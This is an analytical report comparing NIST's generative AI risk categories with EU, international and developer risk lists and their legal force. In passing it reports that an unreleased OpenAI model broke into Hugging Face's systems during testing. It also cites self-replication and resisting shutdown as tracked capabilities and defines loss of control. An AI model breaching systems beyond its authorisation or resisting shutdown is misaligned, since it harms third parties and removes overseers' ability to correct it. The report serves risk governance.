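# NIST's Twelve Generative AI Risk Categories Compared with EU, International and Developer Risk Lists

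## What the four documents are and what force they have

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio, video or code after training on large amounts of existing material. This report compares four published lists of the harms it could cause, from the US standards agency NIST, the European Union, an international panel of scientists, and AI developers. The lists overlap, but they were written for different readers and differ greatly in legal force. An organisation that ignores the NIST list breaks no federal law, while the EU can fine a developer of one of the most advanced models for neglecting the risks on its list.

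### The NIST Profile

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, develops measurements and standards. In January 2023 it released the AI Risk Management Framework, a general method for finding and reducing the risks of any AI system, built on four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The NIST Profile, published in 2024 as *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (NIST AI 600-1), applies that method to generative AI.

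NIST published the Profile on 26 July 2024 because President Biden's Executive Order 14110 had directed the Secretary of Commerce to produce it. Eight staff members and guest researchers worked on it, drawing on public comments and on an open working group. That group kept to four subjects: governance, content provenance (tracing where a piece of content came from), testing before release, and the disclosure of incidents. As a result, most of the actions that NIST suggests in the Profile concern those four, although the list of risks ranges much more widely. The twelve categories are:

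1. CBRN Information or Capabilities: easier access to knowledge or designs for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.
2. Confabulation: false content that a model presents with confidence, commonly called hallucination.
3. Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content: threats, incitement, radicalising material, and advice on self-harm or crime.
4. Data Privacy: leaks, unauthorised use or de-anonymisation of personal and sensitive data.
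5. Environmental Impacts: damage to ecosystems from the computing that models need.
6. Harmful Bias or Homogenization: discrimination, uneven performance between groups or languages, and outputs that grow too alike.
7. Human-AI Configuration: over-reliance on a system, emotional entanglement with it, or undue aversion to it.
8. Information Integrity: content that blurs fact with opinion or fiction, up to large disinformation campaigns.
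9. Information Security: easier cyberattacks with the help of AI, and attacks on AI systems themselves.
10. Intellectual Property: unauthorised copying of protected work, and exposure of trade secrets.
11. Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content: abusive imagery, including synthetic child sexual abuse material and intimate images of adults made without consent.
12. Value Chain and Component Integration: third-party data and components whose origin or quality nobody can trace.

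NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is meant for organisations of every size and sector that design, develop, deploy or use AI, so the Profile is meant for a hospital that buys a chatbot as much as for the company that trained the underlying model. Use is voluntary. NIST is not a regulator and does not penalise organisations that ignore the Profile, though some state laws refer to NIST's guidance, which gives it indirect weight.

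In January 2025 President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had prompted the Profile, but this did not withdraw the Profile. In June 2026 NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* web page still offered the July 2024 text and listed no successor. NIST announced on the same page that it was revising the 2023 parent framework, and in August 2026 it described the revision as still in progress.

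It is uncertain how the revision will change the twelve categories. The White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. That instruction names only the 2023 framework, but the Profile is a companion to the framework, and three of the Profile's categories are close to those subjects: Information Integrity, Harmful Bias or Homogenization, and Environmental Impacts. A future Profile could well narrow, rename or drop them. Until NIST issues one, the July 2024 text is the version to cite, though readers should first check NIST's page for a replacement.

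### Why NIST now writes "Super Intelligence"

Anyone looking for that replacement will need to know that federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI". President Trump ordered the change on 29 September 2026 by signing *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). The order's number is 14434, according to *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), an explainer that NASA updated after the order. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the rule covers correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents but does not change statutes.

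Super Intelligence has the same legal meaning as artificial intelligence, because the order uses the existing statutory definition. That definition covers any machine-based system, even an ordinary spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set. Elsewhere, as Giella notes, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, so a reader who sees "SI systems" in a NIST document could easily take it for a narrower and more alarming category than NIST intends. The definition may still change. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, describes existing legal definitions as unchanged "for now", and Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reported that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new one.

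NIST adopted the term quickly. The day after the order, it modified its topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (NIST, 2017), though the page's menu kept the name "AI Risk Management Framework". *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (NIST, 2026), an October bulletin, lists super intelligence beside cybersecurity and privacy as a field of technology risk. NIST is also changing how it numbers documents. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a November draft on attacks against AI systems, is numbered SP 2400-102, while earlier editions belonged to the NIST AI 100-2 series, which NIST now calls "historical". If NIST treats a revised Profile the same way, a search for "NIST AI 600-1" or "generative AI" might not find it.

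### The EU Code of Practice

The Code is meant to help companies comply with a binding law, the EU AI Act of 2024. Among other things, the Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other firms can build into many products. Providers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act gives little detail on how to do this. The European Commission, the EU's executive, therefore published the Code on 10 July 2025 as a practical way to comply, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The first two concern all providers of general-purpose models. The third concerns only providers of models "with systemic risk", and only this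 chapter contains a list of risks.

Independent experts appointed by the European Commission led the drafting of its *Safety & Security Chapter* over nine months, with several rounds of comment from developers, civil society and other specialists. In an accompanying statement, the experts say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies worldwide would fall under the chapter, and they give OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the models concerned.

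The EU list is narrow because of how the Act defines systemic risk. Under Article 3, the risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. It must also be able to spread at scale and have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The chairs treat the first condition as central, and take it to mean that the risk must stem from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. On that reading, a harm that much weaker models can cause equally well is not a systemic risk, however common it becomes.

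Capability is hard to measure in advance, so the Act uses training compute as a proxy. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) to train it. The Commission's chairs warned that this threshold would become outdated, since estimates suggested that hundreds of models would cross it within a few years, and urged the Commission to update it.

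Every signatory of the chapter must assess four specified systemic risks:

- CBRN: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks.
- Loss of control: humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system.
- Cyber offence: help with attacks on computer systems.
- Harmful manipulation: the use of a model to distort what people believe or do.

The four systemic risks are a minimum, and signatories must also look for others that their models might pose to public health, safety and fundamental rights.

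Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies must comply with the Act whether or not they sign. According to CSET, regulators will presume that a company that adheres to the Code complies with the Act, which reduces its paperwork and legal uncertainty. A company that doesn't sign has to prove compliance another way. When the Code came out, Meta announced that it would not sign, while OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic voiced support. The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included those four as well as Amazon, IBM and Microsoft, but not Meta. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

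The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission can enforce them only from 2 August 2026. From then, acting through its AI Office, it can demand documents from a provider, evaluate a model itself, and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market before August 2025 into compliance. The effect of these powers will depend partly on staffing. The Commission's chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and complained that nobody in the Office was responsible for monitoring the frontier of AI development.

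### The International AI Safety Report

The Safety Report is a review of scientific evidence and has no legal force. It originated at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where world leaders asked for a shared evidence base on general-purpose AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. The first edition appeared in January 2025 and the second, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to the second, including an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, among them the EU, the OECD and the United Nations. The writers had full discretion over the content, and the governments that supported the work do not necessarily share its conclusions.

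The Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, is written for policymakers but makes no specific policy recommendations, and ignoring its findings has no legal consequences. It is an authority on questions of fact, and a regulator or risk manager may want to consult it when deciding how seriously to take a given danger.

The 2026 edition sorts eight risks under three headings:

- Malicious use: AI-generated content and criminal activity (scams, blackmail, intimate imagery without consent); influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks.
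- Malfunctions: reliability challenges; loss of control.
- Systemic risks: labour market impacts; risks to human autonomy.

The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report narrows its scope to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The 2025 edition also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, each of which has its own category in the NIST Profile. The 2025 edition therefore overlaps more with NIST's list than the 2026 edition does.

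Readers who know the EU Code may misread the third heading, because the Safety Report uses "systemic risk" differently. In the report, the term means a broad social harm from widespread use of AI, and the capability of any single model matters less than the number of people and firms that rely on such models. A cyberattack that only the most advanced models make possible is a systemic risk under the Code, but the Safety Report places cyberattacks under malicious use. The report counts labour market disruption as a systemic risk, but this is not among the Code's four specified risks.

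A footnote to the Profile gives a third grouping. In it, NIST suggests that organisations could sort the twelve categories under headings taken partly from the interim version of the Safety Report. It puts Data Privacy, Environmental Impacts and Intellectual Property under "Ecosystem / societal risks (or systemic risks)". None of these three is on the Code's list of four or under the 2026 Safety Report's systemic heading, so the use of the word "systemic" in two documents is not evidence that they mean the same risk.

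### Developers' frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a policy that an AI developer writes for itself. It lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests its models for, usually sets capability thresholds (levels of ability that call for stronger precautions), and describes the safeguards the company will apply in response. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025.

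The lists of risks are short. They usually cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, and some developers add loss of control or manipulation. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 covers CBRN, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, machine-learning research and misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developers did not intend. The main audience is the company's own staff, who have to decide whether a model is fit for release, but governments and customers also read these documents.

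A company can amend its framework whenever it likes, and if it departs from the framework, the main risk is to its reputation. Bengio and colleagues write that most such initiatives are voluntary, but that a few jurisdictions are starting to turn some of the practices into law.

The Code is one way a company's own policy gains outside force. Its signatories commit to adopting a "state-of-the-art" Safety and Security Framework, notifying the AI Office of it, and confirming it at least two weeks before a model goes on the EU market. The European Commission's text requires the framework to define systemic risk tiers (the Code's version of capability thresholds) and describe the safeguards each tier requires. The framework must also give the company's estimate of when a model will pass the highest tier its existing models have reached.

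Even so, CSET points out that each provider decides how much risk is acceptable, although it must set the criteria in advance and cannot loosen them just before a release. Signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks only under limited conditions, so a company's published frontier safety framework may not include everything it has told the AI Office.

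## How a risk gets onto each list and what follows from it

The four lists differ mostly because they use different tests for inclusion. In 2024, NIST looked for evidence of harm. The Code and the 2026 Safety Report focus on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, and developers mostly look for capabilities that could cause harm on a very large scale. A well-documented but modest harm, such as a chatbot inventing a legal citation, easily passes NIST's test but fails the developers' test. The consequences of a listing also vary, from none to keeping a product off the market.

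### Evidence of harm: NIST

NIST included a risk in the Profile only if generative AI creates it or makes it worse, and only if there was empirical evidence for it when NIST wrote the text. NIST states that it did not consider speculative risks that may arise in more advanced future systems, although later versions may add to the list.

NIST's list includes many risks that existed before generative AI but that the technology makes worse. Hacking, plagiarism and biased decisions qualify because generative AI makes them easier or more common. NIST acknowledges that untraceable third-party components are a problem for traditional AI too, but generative models need datasets too large for people to check, and many products reuse the same few models.

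Neither condition sets a minimum size for the harm, so emotional attachment to a chatbot can appear on the same list as nuclear weapons. NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be, but leaves each organisation to rank the twelve categories on that basis. Some effects that NIST mentions have no category. For example, it says that risks to labour markets extend beyond any single organisation, but adds that few studies had yet examined how generative AI affects them.

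NIST applied the evidence condition less strictly than its wording suggests. The entry on CBRN weapons begins with what generative AI may make possible "in the future". It cites research in which language models gave minimal help with planning a biological attack beyond what a search engine offers, and NIST acknowledges that some of the capabilities described are beyond existing tools. Read strictly, the condition would exclude this risk. NIST doesn't explain why it included the risk anyway, but perhaps a body of research on the question was enough, even if that research had found little danger so far.

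### Frontier capability: the Code and the 2026 Safety Report

Under Measure 2.1 of the Code, a risk can reach a developer's list in two ways. The four specified systemic risks (CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation) are on it automatically. The developer must then look for others by a screening process, which the European Commission sets out in three steps:

1. Compile a list of risks that the model could pose, starting from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The developer must take into account incidents, information about similar models, and relevant material from the AI Office and its scientific advisers.
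2. Analyse the nature of each risk and its sources, meaning the capabilities, tendencies and conditions of use that could give rise to it.
3. Decide, from that analysis, which of them are systemic risks of this model.

Developers start the screening by compiling a broad list of risks, and they must draw on the examples in Appendix 1.1. The examples include privacy, discrimination, public mental health, the environment, animal and other non-human welfare, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. Several of these match categories in the NIST Profile.

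The analysis then narrows the list considerably by applying three "essential characteristics", which Appendix 1.2.1 draws from the Act's definition of systemic risk. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale across the value chain, for example through products that other firms build on the model.

Six "contributing" characteristics also inform the decision, such as how fast a harm could happen, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a few people could cause disproportionate damage. A risk does not need to have all of these.

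Since each developer does its own screening, two companies with similar models could identify different additional risks. Anyone who cites the Code in a comparison should therefore say whether a risk is one of the four or only a candidate for screening. Cyber offence, for example, is one of the four, while privacy is a candidate.

The Code also treats future risks differently from NIST. In a recital, signatories recognise the precautionary principle, particularly where scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment. They also recognise that they should extrapolate from current trends in adoption and research when identifying systemic risks. A risk that NIST would set aside as speculative can therefore qualify under the Code if current trends suggest it.

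The 2026 Safety Report also concentrates on frontier AI, but its test only determines what the report covers. Bengio and colleagues include both risks that have already caused documented harm and uncertain ones that could prove severe. Their test is looser than the Code's, since they cover sexual imagery made without consent, which doesn't require a frontier model. NIST had already described in 2024 mainstream websites and apps that offered such imagery, some using custom-built models.

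Because of this focus, the 2026 edition omits subjects that the 2025 edition covered, such as privacy and bias. In the foreword, Bengio explains that the change followed extensive consultation, that rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report would complement other work, including that of a new United Nations scientific panel on AI. None of these editorial reasons implies that privacy or bias had become less serious, so a company would be wrong to drop privacy from its risk register because the 2026 edition omits it.

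### Severity: the developers' frameworks

The most explicit test from a developer is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI tracks a capability if it creates a risk that meets all five of these criteria:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm would be severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
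- Net new: without frontier AI, nobody could cause the harm at that scale, at that cost or with that few resources, using the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or nobody would have a feasible way to put it right.

Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement meet all five of OpenAI's criteria. Some other capabilities could contribute to severe harm but do not meet the criteria. OpenAI puts these in "Research Categories" and studies them further. They include a model's ability to help make nuclear or radiological weapons and its ability to copy itself and resist shutdown.

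These criteria may soon change. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company says it is doing so because the document, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer suits the systems it is building. Readers may want to check for a newer version before relying on the five criteria.

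OpenAI also has a second list with a much lower threshold, so "OpenAI's framework" can mean either one. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in the EU and California, includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The financial figure is less than a hundredth of the one in the Preparedness Framework. The categories also differ, because this document follows the Code's four specified risks and so includes harmful manipulation, which OpenAI does not track under its own criteria. In 2025, the blogger thezvi criticised the company in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* for downgrading and excluding key risk areas.

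Other companies use related tests. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research group that evaluates AI models, quotes 12 developers' policies. Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then sets its threshold at the minimum capabilities the model would need to do so. Meta asks whether frontier AI would "uniquely enable" a scenario that could end in catastrophe. This is close to OpenAI's "net new" criterion, and OpenAI credits Meta's framework as an influence. Anthropic has rewritten its policy since the version METR quotes, but Anthropic (2026) still describes it as a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks.

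Some developers also list risks that are not catastrophic. Nvidia's list includes unlawful discrimination at scale, and Cohere, which sells AI to businesses, lists child sexual exploitation and illegally discriminatory outputs. METR notes that both companies emphasise risks in particular fields of use. It is therefore safer to compare NIST's categories with a named company's policy than with "the developers" as a group.

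### What a listing triggers

NIST suggests voluntary actions for each of its twelve categories, and each organisation can adapt them to its own circumstances. A hospital and a model developer could both follow the Profile and do quite different things about the same risk.

Under the Code, a developer that identifies a systemic risk has to analyse it, test the model for it and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. Measure 4.1 then requires the developer to say in advance how much risk is acceptable, usually by defining systemic risk tiers. These tiers must be measurable and refer to model capabilities, and they must include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The developer must also leave a safety margin, since its tests may underestimate the model and its safeguards may fail.

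Under Measure 4.2, the developer may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. If they are not acceptable, or soon will not be, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and where necessary restrict the model, withhold it from the market or recall it. These duties apply to every systemic risk the developer identifies, including those identified through screening, so the developer has a commercial reason to screen out doubtful cases.

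When setting limits, developers must define tiers for the four specified risks, but may use different criteria for any other risk if tiers are unsuitable. OpenAI sets out three tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control. It sets out none for harmful manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory" and prefers to monitor models after release. This appears to fall short of Measure 4.1, but OpenAI's document is only a public summary, and the full version it must give the AI Office may contain more.

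Developers test their models for the capabilities listed in their own frameworks and add safeguards when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI has two thresholds for each tracked category. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI commits to halting further development of a model at "Critical" until it has specified safeguards that meet that standard.

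OpenAI first applied the higher threshold in 2026. In August it concluded that its forthcoming model Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity, and it confirmed this in *Path to Astra* on 1 September. OpenAI judged that Astra, given suitable tools and access, could find and exploit new weaknesses in many well-defended systems without a human directing each stage. Constantin reported that, in response, OpenAI paused about two weeks of training, put its largest training run on hold, and introduced monitoring that adds roughly 20% to the computing costs of the work it covers.

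The same episode showed that safeguards tied to a threshold offer little protection if the developer does not notice that a model has reached it. During testing, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was not monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

Policies also differ in what happens when safeguards are inadequate. METR found that nine of the 12 policies contained capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. These figures date from December 2025 and may no longer hold for Anthropic, which substantially rewrote its policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's analysis of the rewrite, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place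 in time. The main chapters of the version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), cover industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap, risk reports and governance.

In the Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues summarise what researchers know about each listed risk and where the gaps are. Listing a risk does not require anyone to test a model or change a product.

### The environmental impact of training under each rule

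Training a large model uses a lot of electricity, and generating that electricity can release carbon dioxide. Of the current lists, only NIST's has a separate category for this.

Under NIST's rule, generative AI must create a problem or make it worse, and there must have been evidence of this in 2024. Computing used energy long before generative AI, but NIST describes training and running these models as resource-intensive, and cites a study in which generative tasks such as summarising a text used more energy than simpler ones such as classifying it. It also cites an estimate that training one large language model can emit as much carbon as 300 return flights between San Francisco and New York. NIST acknowledges that there was no agreed method for estimating environmental impacts, but it still listed the risk, as Environmental Impacts, and attached voluntary actions. It evidently wanted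 evidence that a harm was real but did not insist on a reliable measurement of its size.

Under the Code, environmental damage is not one of the four specified risks, so it has to go through the screening. It gets past the first step, because the environment is among the examples in Appendix 1.1. The analysis is where it runs into trouble:

- Is the risk specific to high-impact capabilities? Probably not. The emissions depend on the amount of computing, the hardware and the source of the electricity, and an inefficiently trained model of modest ability could emit just as much. A developer might object that the most capable models generally need the most computing, and that the Act itself uses training compute as a sign of advanced capability. But compute is only a proxy in the Act, and the harm would be the same if the training run failed and produced a useless model.
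- Does it have a significant impact on the EU market? This is arguable. The Act's definition includes harm to public health and to society as a whole, but the contribution of one training run would be hard to isolate.
- Can the impact spread at scale across the value chain? For training alone, this is doubtful, because the emissions happen once, before anyone builds on the model. The case is better for the energy that the model consumes in use, which grows with every product that relies on it.

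A developer could therefore reasonably conclude that training emissions are not a systemic risk, although the Code does not settle the point. If a developer kept them on its list, capability tiers would make little sense, but it could use another criterion under Measure 4.1, such as an emissions limit, and would have to stay within that limit to proceed. The European Commission also requires signatories to report, within 15 days, serious incidents in which their model led to serious environmental harm. Routine emissions from a training run are unlikely to count as an incident.

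The 2026 Safety Report excludes environmental impacts from its scope. Readers can find the scientific evidence on them in the 2025 edition, though its figures are likely to be out of date.

Training emissions fail several of OpenAI's five criteria. Emissions equal to those of 300 return flights would cause far less than hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, so the harm from one run is not severe in OpenAI's sense. The harm is not net new, because many industries emitted far more carbon before frontier AI existed. Testing the model's capabilities would not measure it either, because emissions have to be measured from electricity use. Emissions might count as irremediable, because carbon dioxide is difficult to remove from the air, but OpenAI requires all five criteria. One run would also not meet the lower bar in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, because it would not plausibly cause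 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

The same reasoning applies to many other harms that build up slowly from ordinary use. They can be large in total and still never appear in a frontier safety framework, because no single model or event causes enough of the damage.

### Rare catastrophes and NIST's evidence rule

NIST's rule has the opposite weakness. A catastrophe that has never happened leaves no record of past harm, so a list that depends on existing evidence could omit it until it is too late. Yet under NIST's own definition of risk, an unlikely event can still be a serious risk if its consequences are bad enough. The evidence rule removes such events before anyone has weighed those consequences. By contrast, OpenAI argues in a footnote to its framework that past experience is an important guide to existing risks, but that new ones may require significant safeguards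 against harms "that have never been realized".

The evidence can also change quickly. In July 2024 NIST relied on studies in which language models gave would-be attackers minimal help with biological weapons. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. That is a very different basis for planning, though it does not prove that the models would have helped. NIST had at least listed this risk, but it has no category for humans losing control of an AI system, and its Profile would do little to prepare a reader for an event like the Hugging Face breach.

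The main case for NIST's rule is that the Profile is a general guide, whose intended readers include organisations that only buy or adapt AI systems. A hospital can check whether a chatbot gives wrong dosages, but it can do almost nothing about the chance that a future model will resist shutdown. The number of speculative risks also has no obvious limit, and a long list of them could draw attention and money away from harms that patients already face. Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma", because acting too early can entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

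This defence is convincing for the hospital but much less so for a company that trains advanced models, which is also part of NIST's intended audience. The defence also assumes that NIST will update the list as evidence arrives. NIST said that future versions might add risks, but the July 2024 text is still current more than two years later, and AI capabilities have advanced a great deal since then.

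Tests can show that a model has some of the abilities a catastrophe would require, which gives NIST empirical evidence about the risk even if the catastrophe has never occurred. OpenAI's "measurable" criterion excludes dangers that nobody can yet test for, so it keeps a separate list of subjects for research. NIST could keep a similar list without asking every hospital to plan for the dangers on it. For now, an organisation that only uses AI products can reasonably start from the twelve categories, while a developer of frontier models needs to add risks from the other lists.

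## How to match categories that were drawn up differently

Comparing the NIST Profile with the other lists requires a crosswalk, a table showing which items in one document correspond to items in another, and how closely. Few categories match exactly because NIST, the European Commission and the developers used different criteria to choose their risks. Two careful people can therefore fill in the same table differently, so they should follow the same steps and record their reasons.

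### A procedure for comparing two lists

NIST already has a method for mapping documents, known as IR 8477. Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) set it out in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*. They wrote it for cybersecurity and privacy, but expect it to work for other kinds of information. The procedure below adapts it to lists of AI risks and adds steps 2 and 5:

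1. State the purpose: who will use the table, why, which items it compares, in which direction, and how complete it needs to be.
2. Fix the edition of each text by date or version number.
3. Compare the definitions of the two items and ignore their names.
4. Record the relation between them, with a reason.
5. Record separately how much each document demands.

Scarfone and colleagues advise starting with a sample and asking other experts to review it, which reduces the effect of one person's bias. They also suggest checking the pairs in the opposite direction, which sometimes reveals relationships the first pass missed.

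A comparison should state which edition of each document it uses, because these texts change quickly. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, June 2026) compared several developers' policies with NIST's guidance, using version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic had a newer version in force by July. The label "NIST" is also too vague, because the 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, as Samadi notes, does not name risk categories as developers do. A table should cite the Profile for the twelve categories.

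IR 8477 provides five relations from set theory for step 4. In the table, each relation runs from a NIST category to an item in another document.

| Relation | Name in IR 8477 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | Both have the same content, though the wording may differ |
| Narrower | Subset of | The other item contains everything in the NIST category, and more |
| Broader | Superset of | The NIST category contains everything in the other item, and more |
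| Overlapping | Intersects with | They share some content, but each has something the other lacks |
| None | No relationship | They share no content |

The answer depends on what the mapper compares, so IR 8477 also requires a rationale, which can be syntactic (comparing the wording), semantic (comparing the meaning) or functional (comparing the results of carrying the two items out). It gives the example of two NIST rules on managing identities and credentials that are almost identical, except that one refers to "users" and the other to "individuals". The rules overlap if the mapper compares their wording, but they are equal if the mapper compares their meaning and the two words mean the same thing in their respective documents. For lists of risks, the semantic comparison is usually the right one. The functional comparison is better suited to safeguards and duties, which people can carry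 out, than to descriptions of harm.

For example, NIST's Data Privacy category overlaps with a heading in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks from published lists that Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) describe in *The AI Risk Repository*. The MIT heading covers AI systems that obtain, leak or correctly infer sensitive information. Both categories include leaks and correct inferences, but NIST's also includes harm from wrong inferences about a person. The MIT heading includes the loss of confidential intellectual property, whereas NIST puts the exposure of trade secrets in a separate category, Intellectual Property.

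Scarfone and colleagues recommend the set relations mainly for documents whose items are mostly equal, narrower or broader, with few overlaps. Many categories in AI risk lists overlap, and the label "overlapping" doesn't show whether two categories share nearly everything or almost nothing. Each entry with that label needs a note, like the one above on privacy, about what the categories share and what each leaves out.

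Step 5 needs its own column because two documents can describe the same risk but require very different things. The column should give the item's status in each document (for the Code, whether it is a specified systemic risk or only a candidate for screening), what an organisation must do about it, and the date. Legal force can change while the text stays the same. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), Colorado's original AI law let companies base a legal defence on the NIST framework, but the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026. An older table may therefore list a legal effect that the framework no longer has.

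Two companies could both truthfully report that they had tested for Data Privacy and reach opposite conclusions, because the same test can be easy or hard. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) cites published results for an early version of GPT-4 that was given text containing email addresses. The model disclosed the addresses in 0% of trials when the prompt contained no example of such a disclosure, in 51% after one example, and in 84% after three.

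### Why the units differ

Definitions can be hard to compare because the documents list different kinds of things. NIST names each risk after its outcome, the thing at risk, or its source. It does not say which of these each label refers to, but Environmental Impacts appears to be an outcome, Data Privacy something at risk, and Value Chain and Component Integration a source of risk. The Commission separates these in the Code, which has five broad types of harm, a separate analysis of risk sources, and four specified systemic risks. Developers mostly list capabilities, such as carrying out a cyberattack.

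Suppose a hospital chatbot invents a dose, a nurse trusts it, and a patient is injured. NIST would put the invented dose under Confabulation and the nurse's misplaced trust under Human-AI Configuration, but it has no category for the injury. Under the Code, the injury is a harm to public health, and the model's tendency to invent facts is a source of that risk. A frontier safety framework would probably not include this case, because these frameworks cover dangerous abilities and the accident happened because the model lacked an ability.

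Galdon Clavell and colleagues, who work for the AI auditing company Eticas, argue that most lists of AI risks mix up harms, the ways in which harms appear, and their causes. A list may place "dataset bias" beside "discriminatory outcomes" and "lack of team diversity", although these could all be parts of one problem. They point out that medicine separates diseases from symptoms and treatments. They class NIST's list as organised by what can go wrong. That describes most of the twelve categories well, but it fits Value Chain and Component Integration poorly, since untraceable components can lead to many harms.

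A practical remedy is to rewrite each item, before comparing it, as a full sentence that states what the model does or can do, who is involved, and who suffers what harm. For example, "Cybersecurity" in a developer's framework becomes something like "the model helps an attacker break into well-defended systems, and the owners lose data or services". The mapper can compare that sentence with NIST's definition of Information Security, but should mark any part of it that the source document does not state.

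### The grouping in NIST's footnote

The Profile contains a rough crosswalk of its own. In footnote 5, NIST offers "one possible way" to group the twelve categories, partly derived from the 2024 interim version of the Safety Report:

- **Technical or model risks (malfunction):** Data Privacy; Confabulation; Harmful Bias or Homogenization; Dangerous or Violent Recommendations; Value Chain and Component Integration.
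- **Misuse by humans (malicious use):** Data Privacy; Information Security; Information Integrity; CBRN Information or Capabilities; Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content; Human-AI Configuration.
- **Ecosystem or societal risks (systemic risks):** Data Privacy; Environmental Impacts; Intellectual Property.

Data Privacy appears in all three of NIST's groups. NIST explains this only by saying that some risks cut across the groups, but the placement is defensible. A model can leak personal data by accident, an attacker can extract it on purpose, and developers can collect it from millions of people without their knowledge. But because Data Privacy fits in every group, the grouping is of little help in matching it to categories in other lists.

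Human-AI Configuration's place under misuse is harder to explain. The category covers over-reliance, emotional entanglement and aversion, none of which requires bad intent. Elsewhere in the Profile, NIST distinguishes risks that come from human abuse and misuse from those that "result from interactions between a human and an AI system", and the second description fits over-reliance much better. Perhaps NIST meant "misuse" here to include using a tool badly. Anyone matching by heading would look for the category among the 2026 Safety Report's malicious uses, beside scams and cyberattacks, but the closest subject in that edition, risks to human autonomy, is under systemic risks.

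Information Integrity is listed only under misuse, although NIST's description of it includes false content that people spread unintentionally. The label "Dangerous or Violent Recommendations" is also out of date. BABL AI's *NIST Releases Groundbreaking Framework for Managing Risks in Generative AI* shows that it comes from the April 2024 draft. The final Profile calls the category "Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content", and the change matters because a hateful image doesn't necessarily recommend anything.

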